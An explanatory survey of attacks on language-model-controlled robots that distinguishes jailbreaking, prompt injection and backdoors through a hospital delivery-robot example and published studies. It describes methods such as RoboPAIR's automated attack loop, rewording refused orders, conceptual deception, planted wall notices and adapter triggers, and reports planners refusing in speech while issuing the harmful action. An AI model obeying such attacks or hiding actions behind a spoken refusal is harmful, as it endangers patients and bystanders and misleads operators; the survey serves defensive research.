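# Jailbreaking, backdoor and prompt injection attacks on robots controlled by language models: how to tell them apart and defend against each

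## How a language-controlled robot works and where attackers can reach it

A language-controlled robot takes spoken or written orders in ordinary language and uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to work out what to do. Older robots matched each command against a fixed list written by a programmer. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) explains that an LLM can relate a new instruction to ones it has learned. The operator therefore needs no special phrasing, but many more things can now affect how the robot moves, including a typed sentence, a notice on a wall or a file from a public repository.

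Attacks on language-controlled robots take three main forms. *Jailbreaking* means wording or structuring an order so that the model carries out something its makers or operators meant it to refuse. *Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material the model should treat as data, such as a sign, a document or a transcript, so that the model follows them. A *backdoor* is a response that someone trains or builds into a model before deployment and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, an object, a scene or a state of the robot.

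### One order, from words to motion

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital delivery robot to take a medicine package to Station 101. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) lists medicines, intravenous fluids, lab samples and surgical instruments among the loads that mobile robots carry through hospitals.

If the nurse speaks, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. The robot's sensors are already running. The ward robot in *FollowUpBot* (2025) uses a laser range scanner (LiDAR), a camera that also measures depth, wheel encoders and motion sensors to build a map that identifies beds, walls and restricted zones. Such a map is part of the robot's world model, its stored description of places, objects, people and how they connect.

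A language model needs that description in words. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, store the world model as a graph whose nodes are regions and objects. An edge between two regions marks a path the robot can travel, and an edge between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region. They pass the graph to an LLM as JSON, a plain-text format of labels and values. Range readings can also be converted to text. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, uses software that sorts 360 distance readings into eight directions and writes out which are clear and which are close to an obstacle. The nurse's order, the lettering on a door and the distance to the nearest wall may therefore all be text in one prompt, which is the source of much of the trouble.

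The planner is the language model, or vision-language model, that turns the order and the description of the scene into a sequence of robot actions. Before any order arrives, developers give it a system prompt, a standing text that sets out its role and what the robot can do. For example, the system prompt for a simulated hospital attendant in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) defined 11 robot skills and described the patient room, including the positions of three patients, a nurse and a visitor.

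For Station 101 the plan might run: go to the pharmacy, pick up the package, go to the station, hand the package over. A translation step then turns each item into a structured command that the rest of the software accepts. The third item could look like this:

```json
{"skill": "goto", "destination": "station_101"}
```

Ordinary robot software takes over from here. In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in a simulated warehouse, the LLM picks a goal position and an existing navigation program plans the path, avoids obstacles and follows the route. Some designs give the model finer control. In the system built for *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026), the model's JSON holds a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration, which a control program passes to the robot. Both systems run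 on ROS 2, widely used open-source software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, planner and motors.

The wheels turn, the sensors register the result, and the new state goes back to the planner, which issues the next command or changes the plan. This loop lets the robot find another way round if a trolley blocks the corridor. Because the loop repeats, a false reading or a planted notice can influence the job more than once.

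### Robots with no plan to read

Some robots skip the written plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to motor actions. The notation of Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, shows what goes missing. A robot with a separate planner works in two stages:

- plan = G(order, observations)
- action = Π(observations, plan)

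Here G is the planner and Π is the policy, which chooses each action. A VLA covers both stages, computing the action directly from the order and the observations. It doesn't have to expose any intermediate text that a person or a checking program could read.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder in a vision-language-action model (VLA) converts the image into numerical features, a language-model backbone combines these with the instruction (and often with the robot's joint positions), and a decoder produces the movement. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, the open model that most attack and defence studies target, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstration episodes. Many VLAs also predict a chunk of several future actions from a single observation and carry out the whole chunk before taking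 in a new image, so the robot can't react to visible changes in the meantime.

If the delivery robot had an arm under VLA control, "pick up the package" would produce only joint movements. An inspector could check whether the arm was moving too fast, but would find it much harder to tell whether it was reaching for the right patient's medicine. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, conclude that in such systems the action output may be the only boundary left where anyone can enforce a rule. Research has also moved toward VLAs. Of the 58 attack records they collected up to August 2026, 25 concern VLAs and 14 concern LLMs.

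### What developers put into the model

Chatbot makers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this training carries over unevenly to robots. Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models 270 harmful hospital orders, all stated without disguise. On average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics, as graded by an LLM. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. The study tested only plans, not robot movements, and its newest model dates from April 2026. Even so, these rates are too high for a hospital to rely mainly on refusal training.

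Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples from a particular job. It does not necessarily make a model safer for that job. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit. Because retraining a whole model is expensive, developers often train an adapter instead, which is a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged original. They usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). People share adapters through open repositories, and anyone who installs one lets a stranger's training shape the robot's behaviour. Gong and colleagues therefore count adapters as part of the model.

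### Where an attacker can get in

The delivery robot has four points of entry.

| Point of entry | In the delivery example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's order | The nurse's spoken or typed request | A voice the robot accepts, a login or access to the task queue |
| Sensed or retrieved content | Door signs, package labels, overheard speech, stored documents | A presence in the corridor or a way to edit a document |
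| The model file | The planner's weights or a downloaded adapter | Influence over training or distribution before delivery |
| Messages between components | Sensor data, motor commands, traffic to a cloud-hosted model | Access to the robot's network or onboard software |

Liu and colleagues divide the same system into twelve attack surfaces and assign each attack to the earliest boundary that the attacker directly compromises. By that rule, if a planted sign sends the robot to the wrong ward, the attack counts as entering through the sign, even though the robot's movement does the damage. Raw camera and sensor input appears in 29 of the 58 attack records, the model and its supply chain in 16, the user's order in 15, middleware and networks in 6, and memory and retrieved documents in only 2. They warn against reading these counts as a ranking of danger, because the counts reflect what researchers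 have chosen to study.

Messages between components deserve more attention than six records suggest. By default, ROS 2 does not authenticate them, and Dorzhiev points out that an attacker who can publish fake range readings on such a system could just as easily publish motor commands. The link to a cloud-hosted model is also exposed. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes an interception attack in which the attacker replaces the model's stop command with one to continue. Better refusal training would not prevent this, because the model sent the right command. This is a network attack, not one of the three language attacks. However, an attacker on the same link can also carry out prompt injection by inserting instructions into the data going to the model.

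Fake range readings give the planner a false description of the robot's surroundings but no instruction. This is called context poisoning, and it can make the planner go wrong even when it follows the nurse's order faithfully.

When several robots share a planner, one robot's input can reach the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested a simulated household team in which a single model call receives every robot's observations and returns an action for each. Text planted in one robot's observations could affect its teammates.

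The point of entry alone is not enough to identify an attack. A backdoor enters with the model file, but its trigger may arrive months later as a word in the nurse's order or an object in the corridor.

### When words become a harmful act

A chatbot's maker can train the model to withhold bomb-building instructions because they are objectionable wherever they appear. Few robot commands are objectionable in every setting. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) argue that harm in robotics depends on the situation. For example, moving forward is safe in an empty room and dangerous when a person stands in the way. The robots they tested included the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog whose system prompt lists 24 functions. Stepping back, lying down, taking a picture and describing the people in it are each harmless, but together, in sequence, they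 amount to covert surveillance.

Stopping is fine in most of a corridor, but if the delivery robot stops in front of an emergency exit during a fire, it could cause deaths. A filter that checks only the words of the command cannot distinguish these cases. It also needs the robot's world model, and it will be only as good as that model. This is why Ravichandran and colleagues place their check between the planner and the controller, where it can use the robot's current map.

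Attackers also face the problem of executability, meaning that the model's output must be a valid command the robot can carry out in its current surroundings. A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the harmful text appears, but the same trick on a robot may only produce a call to a function that does not exist. Robey and colleagues tried PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method designed for chatbots, on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner. PAIR succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts, and they attributed the failures to misuse of the planner's functions. Their own method, RoboPAIR, succeeded in all 35. It gives the attacking model the robot's function list and adds a checker that scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell from these figures how much the checker contributed.

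Xie and Wei-Kocsis had the same problem with backdoors. When their poisoned training data altered only an intermediate plain-language instruction, the model still wrote a correct JSON command and the robot did what the user had asked. Altering the JSON itself in the training data made the robot take the turn the attacker had chosen in about 83% of triggered trials, averaged over the models they tested.

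The need for output that the robot can execute is not a reliable defence. In the household system that Nagaraja and colleagues attacked, a separate program converts the model's free-form text into simulator commands, so an attacker presumably doesn't have to match the command format. A VLA removes most of the difficulty of producing an executable command, since its output is already a motor action. In every design, an action can still fail because the path is blocked, the object is out of reach, or collision avoidance intervenes.

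### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts, but studies define success differently. Robey and colleagues counted a written plan to drive dangerously as a success for the NVIDIA Dolphins self-driving model, but required the robot dog to physically carry out the act. Dorzhiev counted runs in which a simulated robot moved towards the wrong zone. Nagaraja and colleagues reported the share of harmful steps that the simulator completed and, separately, the share that the model attempted, which shows how much failed at the execution stage.

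Liu and colleagues propose reporting two rates over the same N trials:

- planning ASR = trials whose plan meets the attacker's goal ÷ N
- execution ASR = trials whose final physical state meets the attacker's goal ÷ N

Suppose 100 attempts on the delivery robot produce 60 plans to divert the medicine, and 20 packages end up in the wrong place. The planning attack success rate (ASR) is 60% and the execution ASR is 20%. Either figure could be reported as the ASR, so it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to plans, commands or motions.

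Clean performance is how often the robot does its ordinary tasks correctly when no attack is present. An effective backdoor barely lowers it. The compromised models that Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested still handled more than 93% of normal commands correctly, so a week of successful deliveries would be little evidence that a robot has no backdoor. Clean performance also matters when judging defences, because a robot that refuses every order has an ASR of zero but does none of its tasks.

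Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's weights and the robot's software interface. A gray-box attacker has partial access and may know which model does the planning and which functions it can call, but cannot access the low-level controllers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch what happens. Robey and colleagues tested one system at each level: Dolphins (white-box), the Jackal (gray-box) and the Go2 (black-box).

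These labels are approximate. The Go2 accepts only voice queries, but the researchers got it to recite its system prompt, ran their attack offline against a GPT model with that prompt installed, and then read the successful wording aloud to the real robot. Backdoors also fit the scale badly, because the attacker in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's study has complete control over the adapter's training but no access to the robot once it is in service.

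## Four questions that tell the three attacks apart

Suppose the delivery robot leaves the pharmacy with a package for Station 101 and takes it to an unlocked storeroom instead. Any of the three attacks could cause this.

In the jailbreaking case, a porter with a valid login wants the medicine. The operator's system prompt allows deliveries only to staffed stations, so the porter says the trip is part of a training exercise, and the planner accepts the storeroom as a destination.

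In the prompt injection case, a nurse gives the ordinary order, but somebody has taped a notice beside the door of Station 101 telling delivery robots to leave all packages in the storeroom. The camera picks up the text and the planner changes the destination.

In the backdoor case, the hospital installed a downloaded adapter months ago. Whoever trained it taught the model to choose the storeroom whenever an order contains the phrase "cold-chain priority", and today a nurse uses that phrase.

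The package ends up in the same place each time, so the robot's route says little about the cause. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Who supplied the hostile content, and what authority did they have?
2. When did the compromise happen?
3. What must be present at the moment of misbehaviour?
4. Which boundary failed: the model's refusals, the separation of data from commands, or the integrity of the model itself?

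### Who supplied the hostile content

The porter is allowed to give the robot some orders, but not this one, and the person who put up the notice isn't allowed to give it any. The adapter's trainer never dealt with the robot, but gained more influence over it than any user has because the hospital trusted the file enough to install it.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI systems partly by what the attacker controls. Jailbreaking requires only query access, the ability to send the model requests. Planting instructions for the model to find requires control of a resource it will read, such as a document or web page. A backdoor requires control of the training data or the model's parameters. The victims also differ, and NIST points out that planted instructions often harm the system's own user, in this case the nurse waiting for the medicine.

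Authority can be written down more exactly. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, describe everything the model reads as a context with three parts:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents and the output of other programs. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. They also rank the channels by authority, drawing on documents from several AI vendors. The model maker's safety rules come first, then the system prompt and the developer's instructions, then the user's message. Documents, web pages and tool outputs have no authority, so nothing in them should override a higher channel, however official it sounds. The porter's attack enters in the middle of this ranking, and the notice enters at the bottom. The adapter has no place in the ranking because it changes the model that processes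 C and isn't part of C itself.

The ranking is harder to apply to robots. A chatbot receives its user's messages and its documents separately, but a robot's microphone on a hospital ward picks up the nurse, a visitor and the television through the same channel, so someone has to decide which of those voices can give orders.

Designers sometimes let an input give the robot orders without quite deciding to. In Dorzhiev's simulated robot, the camera reads a label on an object and the planner acts on it. Even the normal, harmless label is an order to go to zone A. The attack labels added wording to override that order and send the robot to zone B, but an attacker who could replace the label could presumably have printed a plain order to go to zone B. That would be a forged order on a channel the designer had opened for orders, and teaching the model to ignore suspicious wording wouldn't stop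 it.

### When the compromise happened

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) sorts attacks mainly by timing, placing backdoors in the training phase and both jailbreaking and prompt injection in the inference phase, when the model is in use. In the hospital, the adapter was compromised before it arrived, and the misbehaviour came months later.

The notice compromises the robot only when its text enters the prompt, even if somebody taped it up weeks ago. The same robot would deliver the package correctly in another corridor. But the tampered adapter is compromised wherever the robot goes, and in every other hospital that installed it.

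Misbehaviour that continues after a restart is poor evidence of a backdoor, because the other two attacks can also survive one. The backdoored adapter loads again from disk, but the notice containing the injection is still on the wall too, and the robot misbehaves again when it reads it. Some injections are also saved in an agent's stored memory and affect later sessions. Clearing the conversation normally ends the porter's jailbreak, unless the robot has saved the altered task.

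The remedies differ. Somebody can tear down a notice or delete a memory entry, but the hospital has to replace the adapter. Further training may not remove the backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

### What must be present when the robot misbehaves

The porter's attack depends on its wording, because the planner would have refused a plain request to take the medicine to the storeroom. The injection depends on the notice being in view, and without it the robot carries out the nurse's order as usual. The backdoor needs both the altered model and the trigger phrase. Without the adapter, the robot would go to Station 101 even if someone said "cold-chain priority", and with the adapter it still goes there until someone says the phrase.

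A person who finds the porter's order or the notice can usually tell from the wording what the attacker wanted. But the phrase "cold-chain priority" doesn't mention a storeroom, and only the model's weights link the two.

The word "trigger" does not always refer to a backdoor. Some jailbreaks attach strings of apparent nonsense that an automated search has found to work. NIST calls these "universal adversarial triggers" and calls similar strings in prompt injection "execution triggers". Both work on an untampered model by exploiting weaknesses that ordinary training left in it, and the attacker still has to state the request alongside them.

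According to NIST's glossary, a backdoor's trigger must also be rare in normal operation, because accidental activations would reveal the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs someone to supply the trigger. If it is a phrase that staff already use, but only for a few expensive refrigerated drugs, staff will supply it unknowingly. However, somebody might notice that deliveries of those drugs keep going missing.

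### Which boundary failed

The porter got past the model's refusals. In a robot, these come from the model maker's safety training and the operator's rules in the system prompt, and an order can get past either. The training exercise story got past the operator's rule about staffed stations, which no model maker would have thought of.

The notice got past the separation of data from commands, which is already weak. NIST traces many security problems in LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Willison (2024) says in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that he based the name "prompt injection" on the same comparison.

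Models learn to treat some text as commands and some as data, but the distinction seems to depend partly on the text's style. In research that Willison describes, rewriting attack text to look less like the model's expected format for a given role, without changing its meaning, cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. It would be unwise to rely on a distinction that depends this much on style.

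The planner also can't ignore everything written on walls. A hospital may well post a genuine notice that Station 101 is closed, and staff would expect the robot to take it into account. If the false notice merely stated that Station 101 had moved to the storeroom, it would contain no command. That would be context poisoning, and the package would go to the wrong place even if the model separated data from commands perfectly.

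With the tampered adapter, both of those boundaries held. The nurse was entitled to give the order, the order was a proper one, and nobody had planted an instruction in the corridor. The integrity of the model failed. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to find a weakness hidden in a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software. (An attacker can also aim a backdoor at the refusals, using a trigger phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, in which case two boundaries fail.)

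### The three attacks compared

| | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A user entitled to give orders | A third party with no authority over the robot | Someone who trained, altered or distributed the model or adapter |
| Usual victim | The operator, patients and people near the robot | The user whose honest order goes wrong, and the operator | The operator and users who trusted the model file |
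| Timing of the compromise | In use, when the model accepts the order | In use, when the planted text enters the prompt | Before deployment, possibly months before any misbehaviour |
| Activating condition | The wording or structure of the order | An instruction in something the robot sees, hears or retrieves | The trigger, in a model that carries the backdoor |
| Persistence after a restart | Usually none, unless the robot saved the task or conversation | Returns whenever the robot reads the text again | Remains until someone replaces or repairs the model |
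| What the victim can observe | An odd order in the log, from a known account | A normal order and a wrong action, with the planted text in any saved images or documents | A normal order, normal surroundings and a wrong action, while other jobs go well |
| Boundary that failed | Refusals | Separation of data from commands | Integrity of the model |

The row on observation depends on good records and a person who can see what the camera saw. Willison reproduces an image that looks like an empty white square but contains off-white text, which GPT-4 read and followed. A backdoor's trigger can be just as hard to spot. Xu and Parhi list stealth among the standards for a robust backdoor, meaning that triggers should blend into normal data well enough to pass human review and automated checks.

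Context poisoning can leave a log that looks normal. As Dorzhiev points out, when an attacker feeds the robot false range readings, the log shows an obstacle and then a sensible reaction to it. If the robot uses a vision-language-action model, investigators also have no written plan to examine.

### The dispute over definitions

Security bodies and researchers don't agree on how to distinguish these attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines prompt injection very broadly. According to SC Media, its definition covers any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Real Python reports that OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection (LLM01:2025) treats jailbreaking as a form of it in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

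A list of leading risks may need only one entry for jailbreaking and prompt injection. Both attacks put hostile text in front of the same model, a planted document can contain jailbreak wording, and NIST notes that developers can adapt many defences against hostile users to planted text.

Willison thinks merging the two terms does harm. In his definition, jailbreaking tries to subvert safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection requires untrusted text to be joined to a trusted prompt that a developer wrote. His best argument is that a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story, yet pass an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The problem is at least as bad for robots, since "leave all packages in the storeroom" is an ordinary instruction in a hospital. An article on Learn Prompting,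 a site that teaches prompt writing, describes how its author came round to separating the terms after a public discussion that included Willison.

He also argues that prompt injection is far more serious than jailbreaking, because the most common risk from jailbreaking is an embarrassing screenshot. That reasoning doesn't carry over to robots, since the jailbreaks that Robey and colleagues ran on the Go2 made a real machine carry out harmful acts.

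Willison's distinction doesn't depend on who the attacker is, though. In one of his examples, the attacker is the user of a translation app. NIST calls this *direct* prompt injection, in which the user's instructions exploit the higher-trust prompt they are attached to. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the primary user to get round restrictions on the model's output, but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, so its categories don't fully separate the attacks either.

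Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by what it tries to defeat, the model's own safety training, and an injection by how it works. They conclude that the two overlap but "neither contains the other". Making a translation tool write code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. A disguised harmful request sent straight to a bare model is only a jailbreak, because there are no trusted instructions to displace. This is probably the cleanest account for chatbots. It is less convenient for robots, because a planner normally has a system prompt, so most jailbreaks of a robot would also count as injections.

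In their survey of robot security, Huang and colleagues stretch the term "prompt injection" in another way, to cover blurred and noisy camera images, false LiDAR readings and the interception of network traffic. One of those interceptions is the swapped stop command, where no hostile prompt reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis rightly exclude altered images and audio that carry no readable instruction, since a defence that looks for planted commands will find none in a blurred photograph.

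The term "backdoor" is also used inconsistently. Huang and colleagues apply it to some attacks that require no training and instead poison the worked examples in a prompt. Xu and Parhi list PoisonedRAG, which plants false text in a model's reference database, under backdoors and data poisoning in the training phase. NIST lists the same attack as a technique for indirect prompt injection.

The most useful distinction for choosing a robot's defence is between people entitled to give it orders and material without that authority. From here on, *jailbreaking* therefore means a user's own order that defeats either the maker's safety training or just the operator's rules. *Prompt injection* keeps its narrow sense of planted instructions, which excludes false range readings and swapped motor commands. A *backdoor* has to be in the model itself.

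This usage has drawbacks. Much of what NIST calls direct prompt injection becomes jailbreaking, so anyone looking for research on robot jailbreaks has to search for both terms. Published success rates for "prompt injection" may combine planted signs with spoofed sensors, which readers have to separate before comparing studies. Poisoned examples in a prompt become a borderline case, though to the victim they can look just like a backdoor. The division also assumes that the operator has decided which people and channels may give orders. If a robot accepts commands from any voice in the corridor, nobody can say whether a visitor who talks it into a bad delivery is a user or an intruder.

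## How jailbreaking makes a robot accept a harmful order

The porter who wants the medicine needs an order that the planner won't refuse and that produces a plan the robot can execute. Chatbot jailbreaks are designed only to prevent refusal, and on robots they often neither prevent it nor produce an executable plan.

### Why chatbot jailbreaks often fail

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tested 100 existing chatbot jailbreak prompts, of five types, on LLM planners for robots. Without a jailbreak prompt, harmful orders produced harmful actions about 25% of the time. All five types of prompt lowered that rate, one of them to 1%. Many of these prompts tell the model to play a character, which conflicts with the system prompt telling it to control a robot. The model may then agree to the harmful request but answer in prose, so the robot arm doesn't move.

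Automated attacks have a similar problem. Robey and colleagues explain that the chatbot attack PAIR often generates prompts for information, such as a tutorial, when the attacker needs an action. Any code it does obtain may not run on the robot, or may not account for an obstacle in the way.

*POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a jailbreak can succeed by the scoring normally used for chatbots without producing a harmful plan that the robot can execute. The study adapted GCG, which adds a machine-found string of text to a harmful request, to robot planners. On Ministral-8B, GCG succeeded in every attempt by chatbot scoring, but only 55% of attempts produced an executable harmful plan. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 56% and 17%. The researchers suspect that some leftover caution in the model makes it write faulty plans when the order is harmful, though they didn't test this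 directly.

### RoboPAIR

RoboPAIR gets round these failures with four roles, each filled by an LLM:

- The *attacker* writes a prompt. It has the robot's function list and examples of harmful actions.
- The *target* is the robot's planner, which answers the prompt.
- The *judge* scores the answer from 1 to 10 for how far it amounts to a jailbreak, and takes into account whether it contains code.
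- The *syntax checker* scores the same answer from 1 to 10 for whether the robot has the functions it calls.

Both scores go back to the attacker, which tries again for up to ten rounds. The search stops early only if both scores reach a set threshold. With a judge alone, the search could stop at a convincing program built around a "detonate" function that the robot doesn't have. The syntax checker rejects that program, and its score steers the attacker towards functions the robot has. The checker doesn't check whether the path is clear or the object is within reach.

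The 2024 experiments covered seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, with five trials per task. The table gives successes out of 35.

| Method | Dolphins self-driving model (written plans) | Jackal wheeled robot (executed actions) | Go2 robot dog (physical motions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Order restated with less detail | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
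| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The result in the second row is more worrying than the one in the last row. After the robot refused a direct order, the researchers repeated it without the incriminating details. A robot dog that had refused to deliver a bomb on its back would agree to walk forward and sit down, although the first order and the refusal were still in its conversation history. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks are necessary against such robots, which they call "fundamentally unaligned".

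The totals also combine tasks with very different results. All five direct successes on Dolphins came from one task, driving through a stop sign. All five of PAIR's successes on the Jackal came from covert surveillance. On that task, the restated order worked only twice and the template never worked. Choosing seven different tasks could have changed the middle rows considerably.

In another test, the researchers got the Go2 to turn off its obstacle avoidance, because the planner's function list included a function for doing so. Better refusals might have helped, but the manufacturer could also have left that function off the list.

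### Refusing in words while issuing the action

Many planners return a structured answer with one field for what the robot says and another for what it does. Zhang and colleagues found that the two don't always match. In one case, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was ordered to attack someone with a knife, it apologised and declined in the speech field, then put the movement in the action field. The control software acts on the action field, so a robot can refuse aloud while carrying out the order.

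They call this *safety misalignment* and attribute it partly to safety training that contains much more ordinary language than code. They make it more frequent with an attack that requires a complete, structured answer. The attack raised the share of harmful orders that produced harmful action commands from 25% to 66% with GPT-4 Turbo and from 24% to 54% with GPT-4o.

BadRobot includes two other attacks. A *contextual jailbreak* uses role-play that fits the robot's job. *Conceptual deception* describes the movement without mentioning the harm. For example, a model that refused to poison a person agreed to place the poison in the person's mouth. On real robot arms, the attacks produced the harmful motion in 69% of trials on average, compared with 23% for direct orders.

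The mismatch between speech and action is probably the easiest of these faults to fix. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that compares the meaning of the speech and action fields, and it cut the success rate of safety misalignment attacks on the LLaVA-1.5 model from 36% to 21%. An operator could also have the control software discard every action that comes with a refusal. Neither measure helps much against conceptual deception, where the model agrees to the order in both fields. The filter lowered the success rate of that attack only from 60% to 58%.

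### From accepted orders to completed harm

Lu and colleagues separated acceptance from executability more carefully than earlier work. They gave 20 models 150 harmful tasks for a robot arm and scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a harmful, executable plan with no wasted steps). A score of 2 or more counted as acceptance, and 4 or 5 as "execution success". They judged execution success from the plan, so the arm didn't have to move.

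With the standard robot system prompt, the models accepted about 90% of plainly worded harmful orders. The prompt seems to be part of the cause, because it tells the model to act as a code generator. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the orders in that role, but 23% when a bare prompt asked it to turn instructions into actions.

Weaker models sometimes accepted a harmful order but failed to produce a plan the robot could execute. Qwen-2-7B accepted 94% of the orders but produced executable harmful plans for only 48%, while GPT-4o accepted 90% and produced such plans for 87%. If this pattern holds, this accidental protection will disappear as models get better at planning.

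The POEX attack adds a short string of ordinary English words to the order, so that a speech recogniser can transcribe it. Four LLM evaluators then check in turn whether the model accepted the order, whether the plan is harmful, whether its logic works and whether it contains unnecessary steps. Across three open models, the attack got the order accepted 70% of the time and produced an executable harmful plan 60% of the time.

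*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, Blindfold, that never sends the robot an openly harmful request. A separate LLM controlled by the attacker turns a goal such as destroying someone's phone into ordinary steps: pick up the phone, go to the oven, put the phone inside. Blindfold surrounds the most revealing step with harmless ones, and a rule-based program checks that each step is possible. For instance, a one-armed robot can't pick up a second object while it is holding the first.

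The Blindfold experiments also show that a rule-based executability check nearly doubled the share of orders that ended in harm, though it had little effect on whether the planner accepted them. The RoboPAIR results could not show the effect of such a check. In a household simulator with GPT-4o as the planner, 93% of Blindfold's orders got past the defences, and 78% of those (72% of all orders) achieved the intended harm. Without the check, 88% got past the defences, but only 37% of all orders ended in harm.

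In tests on a real robot arm, the planner accepted 18 of 20 harmful orders and the arm completed 12. The researchers used a toy in place of a person and water in place of toxic liquid, but the planner's scene description named a person and toxic liquid. They also supplied object coordinates, so a robot relying on its own vision might have failed more often. The arm's built-in safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout, but a slow, smooth movement can still clip someone's hair.

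### When the model has no refusals to bypass

VLAs don't fit this account easily, because they have no refusals to defeat unless somebody trains them to decline orders. An attacker can still search for text that makes the arm move in a chosen way, much as GCG searches for strings that make a chatbot comply. The text doesn't have to mention anything harmful.

Whether this is jailbreaking depends on the definition. Robey and colleagues define jailbreaking as bypassing a model's alignment, so a model with no alignment can't be jailbroken. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition requires only a malicious input that makes either the language or the action unsafe. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an attack as successful if the outcome matches the attacker's goal, whether or not the model recognises the order as harmful.

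The outcome-based definitions are useful for counting injuries but less useful for choosing a repair. If a VLA obeys a plain order to hit someone, it has no safeguard for the attacker to defeat, and the developer has to add one. If a strange string makes the robot respond to a harmless order with a dangerous swing, the model is failing to follow language reliably, and teaching it to refuse harmful requests won't fix that. "Jailbreak" fits better when the operator has put a filter in front of the VLA and the user's wording gets past it.

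Several of the models that Lu and colleagues tested as planners accepted every harmful order without any attack, so a 100% jailbreak rate on one of them would not show whether the jailbreak had any effect. Researchers therefore need to report how often each model accepts harmful orders without a jailbreak as well. There is less evidence on VLAs. Huang, Yang and colleagues tested no VLAs, but they expect them to share the weakness that Blindfold exploits because VLAs also rely on language models.

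### Results on newer planners

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 590 images of robot and driving scenes, each paired with one harmful and one harmless order. Without any attack, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model built for robots, rejected 88% of the harmful orders and accepted 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98% and accepted 95%. These models look much more cautious than those in the POEX study, but *RoboJailBench* asked them only for a verdict of "okay" or "deny". A model may be more likely to reject an order when asked for a verdict than when a system prompt tells it to write robot code.

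Some attacks removed most of that caution. On 90 scenes covering 18 kinds of harm, Gemini accepted 94% of orders reworded by conceptual deception and 81% of those from RoboPAIR. The contextual jailbreak and safety misalignment succeeded only 7% and 8% of the time. The success rate of conceptual deception ranged from 29% on one dataset to 99% on another.

The verdict format distorts two of these figures. A model that can answer only "okay" or "deny" doesn't output a separate action, so the test can't detect the fault that safety misalignment exploits. The low rate for that attack is therefore weak evidence that newer models have overcome it. The format also inflates the rate for conceptual deception, because the benchmark counts an accepted order as a success even if the rewording has removed the harm along with the harmful words.

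Wang and colleagues ran five attacks against a GPT-4o planner in a simulator and checked whether the harm occurred. Without a guardrail, it occurred in 48% of cases on average, but in only 32% for conceptual deception, the lowest of the five. These results suggest that a robot can accept a harmful order without causing the harm, so the 94% acceptance rate in RoboJailBench should not be read as a 94% harm rate. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may also explain some of the gap.

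### Refusal training and safety prompts

Refusal training helps. When Nakao and Takemoto compared hospital planners, the larger and more recent open-weight models generally did better. But models had more trouble refusing superficially plausible orders, such as adjusting a medical device or delaying an emergency response, than openly destructive ones, and an attacker in a hospital would naturally choose plausible orders.

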